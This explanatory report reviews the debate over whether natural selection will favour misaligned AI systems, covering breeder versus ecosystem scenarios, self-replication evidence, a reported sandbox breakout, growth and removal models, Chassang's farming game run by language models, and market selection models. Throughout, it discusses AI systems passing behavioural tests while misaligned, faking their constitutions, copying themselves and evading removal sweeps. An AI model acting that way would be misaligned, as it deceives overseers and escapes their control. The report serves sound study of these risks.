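The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks began the current dispute with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He pictures many agents acting in the world, whereas earlier accounts considered a single AI in a leading laboratory's server room, and he likens the dangerous agents to an invasive species. He argues that competition between companies already amounts to Darwinian selection, and that it will lead AI systems to preserve themselves, seek dominance and accumulate resources.

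In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, describes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the ecosystem scenario, even from very simple systems.

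Their evidence for this comes largely from programs that copied themselves in a closed digital world. In Tierra, which Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, programs competed for memory and processing time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Tierra shows what can happen once programs copy themselves without a breeder, but its programs could do so from the start, so it isn't evidence about whether AI agents will reach that point.

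The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in 2025 in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that this isn't enough to make the systems selfish, because people with foresight choose which ones to copy and can choose docile ones. They call this domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses control over reproduction as the test for domestication. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated because they mostly choose their own mates.

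The two camps partly agree. Boudry and Friederich concede that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could gravely endanger human societies, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the breeder case less likely to end in catastrophe. The camps disagree about how close the ecosystem case is.

One disputed example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see such methods as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer version of a comment that PNAS published in July 2026, replies that people set the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring. He is right about this program by the test of who controls reproduction, because evading human control doesn't help an agent in the archive unless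 it also raises the agent's score.

### Whether breeders keep control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that the domestication of AI will last, because developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape their control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* describes their comparison with animal and plant breeders, who selected for traits such as more milk or larger fruit, which don't help an organism escape.

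Boudry replies that engineers have made chess computers stronger for decades without making them any harder to control. Chess is a weak test, though, because skill at chess, unlike skill at writing software and finding security flaws, gives a program no means of interfering with its operators. Commenters on Boudry's later essay pointed to OpenAI's agents, which in July 2026 broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that capable agents can act outside the limits their operators set, but selection for this tendency would also require that agents with it leave more copies than agents without it.

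The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", since a platform may favour agents that hold users' attention and criminals may favour agents that are good at attacks. Boudry compares this with medieval crops, which thousands of farmers bred in many directions because their goals differed. He thinks that having varied breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type.

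An agent that a criminal breeds for theft is aligned in the narrow sense that it does what the person responsible for it intends, however much harm it does. A misaligned type gains from having many breeders only if some of them copy it without noticing, or without caring, that it doesn't do what they intend. A platform that ranks agents by the attention they attract could easily copy a misaligned type in this way.

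### What a breeder's tests can miss

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under full human control can go wrong. People will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a variant does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would miss it about 90 percent of the time. The variant then looks as good as any other to the breeder, so it can become common by chance, as unconditional cooperators did among reciprocators. If it also does its ordinary work slightly better, the breeder will actively spread it.

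Boudry grants that evaluators may see only behaviour, but points out that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. Dogs' good behaviour, however, doesn't depend on their recognizing a breeding trial. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Richards 2026) describes a toy experiment that shows how programs can evolve to behave differently in a test than in ordinary conditions, without anyone designing the difference. The experiment started with random 32-byte programs that had no built-in way to reproduce. Mutation and chance encounters produced programs that copied themselves, and those that passed a test by computing a polynomial correctly got more encounters. Under a constraint modelled on metabolism, programs became more likely to halt early during the test and to keep running, and copying, when they met another program.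 These programs hid nothing, since they still had to solve the problem, but a tester who saw only how they behaved in the test would not have predicted how they behaved when they met other programs.

The sides disagree most sharply over deception. Boudry first argued that language models produce deceptive text because they continue stories written by people, and that laboratories respond by retraining them, so deception lowers a model's chances of being copied. Critics replied that deception, whatever its source, gives AI systems leverage over people, which they could use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry answered that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on its success.

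That is plausible for one running copy. It is less convincing for a series of versions, because developers decide which version to release partly by how it behaves in tests, and a version that only appears aligned may pass. Retraining also works only against behaviour that somebody has detected. So the loop Boudry says is missing could exist between versions, but it would be weak, because there are few generations and developers can intervene in each.

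### Three ways to gain share

A misaligned strategy could spread because people deploy more of it, because it copies itself, or by *conversion*, in which an existing agent adopts another agent's strategy and no new agent appears. These routes differ in what a new misaligned agent inherits and in what can remove it:

| Route | What the new agent inherits | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| People deploy more copies | Weights, prompt, tools and adapters, as the developer or user packaged them | Users switch to another system, or the developer retrains or withdraws it |
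| It copies itself onto computers it gains access to | Whatever it can move, at most the weights, the code around them and the software they need | Owners delete it, close its accounts or repair the flaw it used, or its money runs out |
| It converts other agents | Instructions, memories or tools, while the converted agent keeps its own weights | Operators clear the memory, restart from a clean copy or block the messages |

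Deployment can break the assumption that a newcomer is rare. A company can replace every copy of a model overnight, so a new type may start with half of the population instead of a tenth of a percent. An invasion barrier of 30 percent would stop ten new agents but not an update of that size. A company can also remove a type overnight by withdrawing every copy.

An agent has more difficulty copying itself if it doesn't have its own weights. If it reaches its model through a company's service, it can copy only its prompt, memories and code. Every copy then depends on that service, so the company can remove the whole lineage by cutting off access. If the agent has the weights, nobody can stop every copy this way. To limit self-copying, Rana and Singh propose barring agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised, and requiring agent variants to carry signatures that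 developers can revoke.

Conversion works like the imitation that the replicator equation can describe, and it needs no spare computers. While converters are rare, nearly every agent they meet is unconverted, so each converter gains followers at a steady rate. Later parts of this report cover formal models of agents that refuse misaligned partners and of markets that determine which systems people copy, then experiments in which strategies spread between language-model agents.

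### Evidence that systems can copy themselves

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication strictly. Without human supervision, the agent must set up a complete working copy of itself on other machines, including its weights, application code and the software environment they run in.

The April PNAS paper held that no known agent could replicate itself fully. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite two results that suggest otherwise. In tests reported in 2025, AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt. In tests reported in 2026, they made unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting security weaknesses in the host computers. Müller and colleagues say this ability isn't yet a product of evolution but allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

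These results weaken the claim that self-copying is far off, but they don't establish a growth rate, which also depends on how often a copy finds another machine and how long it lasts there before someone deletes it. A system that can copy itself in a controlled test may still die out elsewhere.

### An illustrative growth account

Suppose we could measure all of this. While misaligned agents are rare, their growth rate would be

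net growth = copying + conversion − removal

Copying here includes the copies that people make. The following figures are invented to show how the account works. Misaligned agents increase by 8 percent a week through copying and by 4 percent through conversion, and people remove 10 percent a week. Aligned agents grow by 5 percent a week after all their own losses. If 10 misaligned agents start among 9,990 aligned ones and the rates stay constant, a year later the population looks like this:

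| | Removal at 10% a week | Removal at 5% a week |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agents' net growth per week | 2% | 7% |
| Misaligned agents after a year | 28 | 381 |
| Aligned agents after a year | 134,500 | 134,500 |
| Misaligned share after a year | 0.02% | 0.28% |

With removal at 10 percent, the misaligned agents nearly triple in number while their share falls to a fifth of what it was. With removal at 5 percent, they gain share but would need more than six years to reach half. With removal between 7 and 12 percent, they grow in number while losing share. The number therefore matters more to a security team worried about damage per agent, and the share matters more to one worried about agents tipping a whole market.

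The comparison also depends on aligned agents growing at 5 percent. If people stopped adding them because they had enough, that growth would fall to zero, and a misaligned type still growing at 2 percent would start to gain share.

The line of a single misaligned agent can also die out by chance, with probability 10/12, or 83 percent, when removal is at 10 percent, and 42 percent when removal is at 5 percent. These values apply when people find and remove agents one at a time, but a single security update might remove 95 percent of them together. If that happened once a year, it would lower the long-run growth rate by about 5.8 percentage points a week, from 7 percent to 1.2 percent.

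Removal can also leave a population that is harder to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistance. Suppose 100 of a million copies are hard to detect, and each sweep deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies and half of the hard-to-detect ones. After three sweeps, about one ordinary copy and a dozen hard-to-detect ones remain. If they can still copy themselves, the next population will consist mostly of hard-to-detect copies, and each sweep will remove only about half of it.

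Boudry agrees that feral AIs would be hard to eradicate, but he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. This comparison depends on how fast the AIs multiply. If defenders need ten weeks to respond, ten agents growing at 12 percent a week will by then have become about 33, while ten agents that double every week will have become more than 10,000. Boudry allows for an exception if an AI improved itself too fast for anyone to react, but he considers this very implausible.

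### Computers that aligned systems don't use

Boudry also expects feral AIs to lose because they would have to compete with docile ones. This protection seems only partial, because in the Lotka–Volterra model a weaker competitor can invade if it uses something that the resident doesn't. The application to AI below is an inference and uses invented numbers, since nobody has measured competition coefficients between AI agents.

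Suppose paying customers support 100,000 aligned agents, and hijacked machines, forgotten cloud accounts and stolen credit could support 2,000 misaligned ones. If both kinds depended on the same customers and machines, the competition coefficient would be 1, and the misaligned agents would face the equivalent of 100,000 competitors with resources for only 2,000. They can invade only if the coefficient is below 0.02. At 0.01, they face the equivalent of 1,000 competitors, so they grow, and if they barely affect the aligned agents, they settle at about 1,000, or 1 percent of the total. They can persist without doing any job better than the aligned agents because they mostly use different resources.

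The competition coefficient should depend on how the misaligned type spreads. A type that spreads because people deploy it competes with aligned agents for customers, so it has to serve them at least as well or appear to. A type that runs on hijacked machines may hardly compete with aligned agents. A type that spreads by converting aligned agents uses them as a resource, as a parasite uses its hosts, so a larger resident population gives it more to convert.

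Well-aligned AIs could still protect people by hunting the others, as Boudry recommends. In the growth account, hunting raises the removal rate, even for agents that live on resources nobody else wants. Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the less reassuring precedent of cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen through photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. The cyanobacteria weren't parasites of those organisms and gained nothing from their decline. Similarly, an AI system that spread efficiently could take electricity and computing power that people depend on, without competing with any aligned agent for customers.

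Despite these disagreements, Boudry endorses the PNAS paper's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. In their reply, Müller and colleagues invoke the principle that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cheap protection against irreversible harm. Boudry objects that this principle ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology, and cites the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries avoided nuclear power. He may be able to support the ban on releasing self-replicating agents because people would give up much less than under a ban on AI development. It would close the self-copying route but leave deployment and conversion open.

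## Aligned agents that refuse to trade with misaligned ones

Reciprocators keep defectors out by refusing to keep cooperating with them. In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents could similarly protect people by refusing to trade with agents that don't look after people's interests. His setting is close to the ecosystem scenario. Agents make nearly all decisions about production, and people influence them only by writing their initial instructions. Afterwards, nobody withdraws bad agents or makes more copies of good ones.

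### The farming game

Half of the agents run barley farms and half run hops farms. Barley and hops are worthless apart, but together they make beer. In each round, every barley farm meets a randomly chosen hops farm, and if both agree to trade, each gets one unit of beer. A farm then gives a fraction s of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms close each round, and the remaining farms compete for their places, each winning with probability proportional to its investment. A new farm follows the same instructions as the farm that won the place.

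In this game, an aligned farm gives some of its beer to people and a selfish farm keeps all of its beer. If an aligned farm gives away half, it invests half as much as a selfish farm with the same amount of beer, so it wins half as many new farms. People give nothing back, so the farm never recovers the loss.

This makes alignment harder to sustain than cooperation. Two reciprocators earn far more together than two defectors do, but two selfish farms make just as much beer as two aligned ones and invest all of it. Chassang draws the same contrast with an earlier model of punishment by Robert Boyd and colleagues. In that model, groups that enforce cooperation also outgrow other groups, whereas giving beer to people slows the growth of a whole group of farms.

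### How rules unravel from the top

The simplest aligned type is the altruist, which gives half its beer to people and trades with everyone. A selfish newcomer among altruists invests twice as much as each of them does. If 40 of 100 farms die each round, as in Chassang's simulation, selfish farms multiply by 1.4 a round while they are rare. Starting from one farm in a hundred, they would make up half the population after about 15 rounds.

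Suppose instead that every farm gives half its beer to people and trades only with farms that also give half. A selfish newcomer among these *enforcers* finds no partner, makes no beer and wins no new farms. But an altruist does exactly as well as an enforcer, because there are no selfish farms to reject. Altruists can therefore become common by chance, as unconditional cooperators did among reciprocators.

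A rare selfish farm can trade with the altruists, so it does better than everyone else once altruists make up more than half the population. The enforcers then decline fastest, because they turn away a growing number of selfish partners. The selfish farms take over, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma reciprocators could often still drive the defectors out at this point.

Enforcers could add a rule against trading with farms that don't enforce. Farms could then no longer drop the first rule without penalty, but nobody would check whether they kept the second. Chassang proves that every finite chain of rules has this weakness. A farm can always drop the highest rule in use without penalty, and the rule below it then becomes the highest. Cooperation in a repeated game with a known last round unravels in much the same way.

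Under the proof's strict standard, a population fails if, after newcomers arrive, its mix of types doesn't return exactly to what it was. The all-selfish population meets this standard because a newcomer that gives beer away invests less than the residents, and one that insists on any trading rule finds nobody it will trade with.

### A rule that includes itself

Chassang ends the chain with *norm enforcers*, which reject any farm that lacks one of their rules, including the rule to reject such farms. A farm that drops any rule then loses its trading partners. Each farm in the model weighs the beer it would make against its dislike of the partner's missing rules, and Chassang assumes that the dislike of even one missing rule outweighs the beer.

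A rare newcomer of any other type can trade only with its own kind. If newcomers make up a share p of the population, they earn at most p on average, while norm enforcers earn (1 − s) × (1 − p). Norm enforcers therefore drive the newcomers back as long as p is below

(1 − s)/(2 − s)

This is the invasion barrier. It is one third if farms give away half their beer, 47 percent if they give away a tenth, and 9 percent if they give away nine-tenths, so more generous farms are easier to replace. Norm enforcers that give away half their beer can replace selfish farms only if they start with more than two-thirds of the population.

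Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, found a similar pattern in two-player games generally. If players can see each other's preferences, in most games only types that treat different kinds of partner differently can be evolutionarily stable.

### Ten farms and endless mutation

The barrier stops a few selfish farms at a time, but with endless mutation enough of them can accumulate by luck. To see which type would hold the population longest, Chassang considers N farms of which one is replaced at a time. If k of them are selfish and the rest are norm enforcers, the number of selfish farms is (1 − s) × (N − k)/k times as likely to fall by one at its next change as to rise by one. With ten farms that give half:

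| Selfish farms | Chance of losing one, relative to gaining one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.06 |

As in Moran's model, each additional selfish farm adds to the chance of fixation. The second adds 4.5 times as much as the first, the third twice as much as the second, and so on. All ten contributions must add up to 1, so the first is 1/38.4. A lone selfish farm therefore takes over with probability 2.6 percent. The last contribution is the chance that a lone norm enforcer takes over nine selfish farms, which is only 0.005 percent. In general, the two chances are

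selfish farm among norm enforcers: 1/(2 − s)^(N − 1)

norm enforcer among selfish farms: ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N − 1)

A neutral type would have a 10 percent chance of taking over, so both types are good at keeping newcomers out, but the selfish type is far better at it. If mutations in both directions are rare and equally likely, the ten farms are all selfish 512 times as long as they are all norm enforcers, and this ratio doubles with every farm added. Norm enforcers are therefore evolutionarily stable but not stochastically stable.

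Other models of exclusion are more encouraging. In Sasaki and Uchida (2013), *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, cooperators who shut free-riders out of a common benefit can spread even when rare, although excluding others lowers their own payoff and sometimes fails. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, found that exclusion always outperformed punishment of the same kind. In a simulation by Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, groups sustained cooperation when they admitted only candidates whom every member accepted, but not when anyone could join.

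These models describe groups whose members benefit from one another's contributions, so shutting out a free-rider leaves more for the rest. But a farm that turns a partner away gains nothing and loses the beer from that round. Rare norm enforcers would fail even if they always found each other, because two of them together invest half as much as two selfish farms.

### Enforcers that wait for a majority

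Chassang therefore proposes *pragmatic* enforcers, whose behavior depends on how common they are. In his numerical example, they act exactly like selfish farms while they make up less than half the population. Once they reach half, they trade only with each other but still keep all their beer. They start giving some away at 85 percent and give away the full half of it at 95 percent.

Under these thresholds, a pragmatic farm is never at a disadvantage against a selfish one. When pragmatic farms are in the minority, they do as well as selfish farms, so their numbers drift by chance. When they are in the majority, exclusion hurts selfish farms more than giving hurts pragmatic ones. Chassang proves that if pragmatic farms give at most half and don't start giving until they are two-thirds of the population, the population is all pragmatic at least half the time, provided mutations are rare and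 equally likely in both directions.

In the example with ten farms, his formulas give a much better result than this guarantee. A lone pragmatic farm has a 14 percent chance of replacing nine selfish ones, and a lone selfish farm has a 0.15 percent chance of replacing nine pragmatic ones. The population is then all pragmatic about 99 percent of the time. If farms lost the pragmatic rules a hundred times as often as they acquired them, that share would fall to 49 percent.

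### The simulation with language models

Chassang also had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, run 100 farms for 100 rounds. Each farm had a *constitution*, a list of at most ten principles of up to 50 words each, and could read its partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade. Farms also chose between seeds whose yields they had to learn, and the constitution was their only memory. After each round, new farms replaced 40 of the old ones and inherited the winning farm's constitution.

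Constitutions changed in two ways. Each round, every farm had a 25 percent chance of having the model rewrite one of its ten slots from scratch, using only that farm's latest results. Every farm then revised its whole constitution, with instructions to keep existing information and add what it had learned. Chassang chose the high rates of turnover and rewriting to save time and money.

He ran each of four starting constitutions ten times, with all 100 farms starting with the same one. The altruists' constitution had principles to return at least half the beer to people and to avoid rotten seeds. The enforcers' added a refusal to trade with farms that didn't commit to giving 40 percent, and the norm enforcers' also required trading partners to refuse those farms. Pragmatic farms gave 50 percent if their partner had committed to giving and 30 percent otherwise. They applied all their trading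 rules if people had received more than 40 percent of the beer in the previous round. Otherwise, they required only that a partner give something.

| Starting constitution | Percentage of beer that people received | Units of beer that people received | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
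| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave people a larger fraction of the beer than ordinary enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades. Only the pragmatic farms clearly improved on the ordinary enforcers in both respects. Chassang got the same order in ten runs with another model, Qwen3-8B, with percentages of 17, 25, 27 and 34. The pragmatic farms also came first in two single runs with gpt-5-mini, but in one of them norm enforcers did slightly worse than ordinary enforcers.

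People received less beer over time under all four constitutions. Over the last 20 rounds, they got only about 6 percent of it under each of the first three. The pragmatic farms gave people a larger share throughout, but that share also fell. Farms seldom deleted their commitment. Instead, they weakened it, added conditions to it, or replaced it with notes about seeds and growth. Many still turned partners away in the last rounds, even though the giving that this was supposed to protect had declined.

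### Why every constitution lost ground

Chassang offers the fixation result as part of the explanation for the norm enforcers' collapse, but it can't explain much of it. With 100 farms that give half, a lone selfish farm takes over with probability (2/3)^99, or about 4 in 10¹⁸. Ten selfish farms that appeared together would succeed about once in 65 million attempts, while each run included only about 2,500 rewrites. The exact odds differ because the simulation replaced 40 farms at a time instead of one, but they are far too small for that to matter. The theory also predicts that pragmatic farms should persist, but they declined too.

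Chassang suggests another reason, that mutation is lopsided, because there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle than to rediscover it once it is gone. In the simulation, a farm had a 25 percent chance of a rewrite each round and the rewrite changed one of ten slots, so any given principle had a 2.5 percent chance of being overwritten. If an overwritten commitment to people never returned, and selection neither helped nor harmed farms that kept it, only 8 percent of farms would still have the commitment after 100 rounds. People would have received 18 percent of the beer over the whole run, more than they got from the altruists and less than they got from the enforcers. Enforcement thus seems to have slowed a loss that rewriting would have caused anyway.

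This kind of loss can break through an invasion barrier without any luck. Suppose that each norm enforcer has a fixed chance per round of turning selfish and never turns back, and that 40 percent of farms are replaced each round. Exclusion then shrinks the selfish share by at most 3.7 percentage points a round, and it does so when about 17 percent of farms are selfish. Whether this is enough depends on the rate of loss:

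| Norm enforcers that turn selfish each round | What happens to the selfish share |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | Settles at about 7% |
| 5% | Passes one third in round 27 and nine-tenths in round 35 |
| 7.5% | Passes one third in round 9 |

The dividing line, about 4.3 percent, falls between a norm enforcer's 2.5 percent chance of losing its commitment to people in a given round of the simulation and its 7.5 percent chance of losing one of its three principles about giving and trading. The table is cruder than the simulation, where farms lost their principles by degrees and the decline was more gradual. But it shows that steady erosion could cause a collapse that is almost impossible under the fixation result.

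A run with a tenth as much rewriting would test this explanation. If lopsided mutation is responsible, norm enforcers in that run should hold more than 90 percent of the farms for all 100 rounds. Chassang's additional runs changed the model and the choice of principle to overwrite, but not the rate of rewriting.

Experiments outside the farming game also suggest that agents lose rules more easily than they gain them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested language models with and without a memory of past tasks. Models that gave no unsafe responses without memory sometimes gave them with it. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that initially aligned models moved towards unaligned behavior as they adapted to experience, and that current training methods gave them little protection. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a likely mechanism, in which an agent loses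 detail each time it summarizes its notes.

In a theoretical model, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds that an agent with limited memory unlearns rules of conduct faster when only its task performance is rewarded. Chassang's farms had room for only ten principles, including what they knew about seeds. None of this work measures how often agents recover a lost rule, so the size of the imbalance is unknown. The imbalance may not be total, because language models were trained on a lot of text about charity and business ethics, and Chassang expects them to reintroduce a concern for people now and then.

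### When exclusion stops working

Norm enforcers keep out a rare selfish farm only if it gets less than a fraction 1 − s of the beer it would make with willing partners. For farms that give half (s = 1/2), the limit is half of that beer. A selfish farm could exceed the limit by deceiving its partners, finding others of its kind, or producing on its own.

Deception is the most obvious danger, because the model assumes that every farm sees its partner's real constitution. Cheaters could fake a constitution, just as they could fake a handshake in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* illustrates this problem with the "green beard", Hamilton's imaginary gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others who have the mark. A farm that promised half its beer and kept everything would outgrow the norm enforcers unless they recognized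 and rejected it in more than half of its meetings.

Chassang regards visibility as a design choice, since a developer can publish its agents' constitution, as Anthropic does. He concedes that it is harder to check whether an agent applies it to every decision. In his talk *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, Alan Chan of the Center for the Governance of AI proposes that agents carry authorization signatures. A signature can show who is responsible for an agent, but not that the agent keeps its promises.

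Agents could instead judge partners by their conduct. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents that passed on gossip became less and less willing to cooperate with a greedy agent as its reputation spread. Most models also did better than two attackers who praised each other and falsely criticized honest agents, though weaker models sometimes defected and lied about it. These results are encouraging for excluding misaligned agents, but the agents in the study profit from each other's cooperation and notice when a partner cheats them. An agent that trades with a farm loses nothing when the farm cheats people, so it has less reason to notice.

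Selfish farms could also seek each other out. If more than half of a rare selfish farm's meetings were with other selfish farms, it would outgrow norm enforcers that always rejected it. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, found that when individuals choose their partners, the preferences that last are those that favor similar partners and efficient outcomes. In the farming game, the pair of farms that grows most efficiently gives people nothing. Partner choice may therefore help selfish farms more than aligned ones, although Wang and Wu didn't study this game.

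Exclusion also doesn't work against a farm that can grow barley and hops itself, or make more than half as much beer without a partner. Chassang accepts that his approach can't work if production becomes highly concentrated. He doesn't think the dominance of a few model providers would be enough to defeat it, because many separate agents can run on one model. But one faulty update to that model could turn enough of them selfish at once to pass the barrier.

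The test assumes that people have no control, which makes it harsher than reality because people could remove selfish farms and reward generous ones. But it is also more lenient than reality because all 100 farms start with the same constitution, whereas a real market would start with agents from many developers. Norm enforcers with differently worded rules might reject each other, and none of them would start with the two-thirds majority they need to displace selfish farms.

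### Whether an agent that stops giving is still aligned

Pragmatic farms last longer because they stop being generous when it would cost them too much. In Chassang's numerical example, a population that is 80 percent pragmatic gives people nothing. His measure of long-run alignment there is the share of farms that aren't selfish, so it counts all the pragmatic farms as aligned.

If alignment means acting as the responsible people intend, a pragmatic farm that keeps its beer is aligned, because people wrote the exception into its rules. Chassang defends the exception by arguing that a principle that adapts to survive may do more good than one whose followers die out. In a July 2025 talk on whether good values can compete, Carlsmith discussed a more general version of this hope, in which agents with good values might copy the growth strategy of agents that care only about growth and use the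 proceeds for good later. He warned that this can fail, and that some good values may be at an inherent disadvantage. In the farming game, people may never receive the deferred benefit. A lone pragmatic farm among 99 selfish ones has less than a 2 percent chance of taking over, and people get nothing until pragmatic farms make up more than 85 percent of the population.

The exception also makes the farms harder to supervise. A pragmatic farm in the minority behaves exactly like a selfish one, so people can't tell from its conduct whether it would start giving again. Other agents could also exploit the exception. In the simulation, pragmatic farms relaxed their trading rules whenever people had received less than 40 percent of the beer in the previous round, and a group of farms could cause that by withholding theirs. The simulation's pragmatic constitution is easier to defend as aligned than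 the theorem's, because it required farms to keep giving 30 percent even to people whose other suppliers had stopped, but that commitment eroded too.

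## Markets and people that decide which AI systems are copied

Unlike the people in the farming game, companies and users today choose which AI systems to buy, run and copy, so selection works largely through their choices. These choices keep out misaligned systems only if people can recognise such systems and have a reason to reject them.

Two economists, Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether an ordinary competitive market would do this.

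### Machines that make machines

In Ely and Szentes's model, firms own machines, and AI software on each machine decides what it makes. The machine can make either more machines or consumption goods for people, and the software copies itself onto every new machine. Software that favours making machines therefore ends up on more of them. Taken literally, the model describes robots that build robots, but it also stands for AI that helps to train new AI.

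Suppose machines wear out after one period, and the economy has 100 units of electricity per period. A machine that receives e units makes 4e/(1 + e) units of output. With 100 machines, each receives one unit of electricity and makes two units of output. One unit replaces the machine and the other goes to people, who get 100 units in total. No other number of machines would leave them more. With 150 machines, for example, they would get 90.

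A copying error then produces a machine that makes 1.2 copies of itself before it makes anything else. The mutant uses the same amount of electricity as a resident, so it leaves 0.8 units for people instead of 1, while its numbers multiply by 1.2 each period.

The first welfare theorem of economics states that competitive prices lead selfish buyers and sellers to an efficient outcome. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) predicts that AI shoppers will bring markets closer to this outcome by comparing prices automatically, but it describes Ely and Szentes's result as a stark failure of the theorem.

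### What buyers can see

AI is *transparent* in the model if buyers know exactly which software a machine runs, so that each kind of software has its own price. In the efficient economy, a machine, a unit of goods and a unit of electricity all cost 1. A firm that runs the mutant pays 1 for electricity and gets 0.8 units of goods and 1.2 copies. If each copy sells for less than one-sixth, the firm loses money by running the mutant, so it leaves the machine off and the mutant's line ends.

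Transparency lets the market keep mutants out, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The price of mutants can stay low, because each one is worth only what its goods and copies will sell for. But the price can also stay at 1, in which case the firm breaks even and gives the mutant full power, and the mutant spreads. In their first theorem, Ely and Szentes prove only that some efficient outcomes are stable under transparency.

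If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity, so the mutant invades. The only stable outcome is an economy of machines that make only machines. In the example there would be 300 of them, each with a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to make one replacement. People get nothing, and the prices of machines and electricity fall to zero. No newcomer can make more than one copy of itself, because no machine has more than one unit of output. A newcomer that makes goods instead of fully replacing itself dies out.

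Switching off two-thirds of the machines wouldn't help people, because the rest would use the extra electricity to make more machines. People would need different software, and in the model they can't rewrite it.

### Why small mutants escape notice

In the third case, which Ely and Szentes consider the most realistic, buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine made, and prices can depend on it. Suppose the error lies between −0.1 and +0.1, and larger errors are less likely. An efficient machine never gives a reading above 1.1, so such a reading shows that the machine is a mutant. Any lower reading could come from an efficient machine, and buyers treat it as if it did.

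Suppose also that firms never run the copies of an exposed mutant, which is the worst case for its line:

| Copies the mutant makes | Chance that the reading exposes it | Growth factor per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 100% | 0 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.02 | 2% | Just under 1 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |

Halving a mutant's excess halves its advantage but cuts its chance of exposure to a quarter, so a mutant with a small enough excess always gains more from copying than it loses through exposure. Ely and Szentes prove that if the readings are at all imperfect, the efficient outcome is unstable and only the outcome in which people get nothing is stable.

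The theorem concerns stability, not the speed of invasion. A type with a growth factor of 1.005 needs about 1,400 periods to rise from 0.1 percent of the machines to half. If the errors were ten times smaller, the fastest-growing mutant would need almost 140,000 periods. Better monitoring can therefore delay an invasion for longer than anyone might care about, but never makes it impossible.

The proof also requires errors to become vanishingly rare near their maximum size. If every error between −0.1 and +0.1 were equally likely, 5 percent of readings would expose the mutant with 1.01 copies, reducing its growth factor to 0.96. Mutants with more copies would do worse. Buyers in the model see only one reading per machine and keep no records of its ancestors. If they could pool 400 readings from one line, even an excess of 1 percent would stand out from the noise.

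Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests dropping the model's assumption of constant returns to scale, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. The fixed supply of electricity already has much of this effect, since 300 machines make only one and a half times as much as 100. The post also proposes contracts that reward machines for behaving well. These could work on machines that respond to incentives, but the machines in the model follow a fixed rule no matter what they are paid. Finally, the post suggests letting mutants reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people, which might keep consumption from falling.

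Foresight isn't enough in Ely and Szentes's model. Every firm chooses sensibly and people can cut any machine's power, but nobody can pick out a machine that is only slightly selfish. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine*, by contrast, relies on foresight even for ruthless markets.

### Restoring systems after a failure

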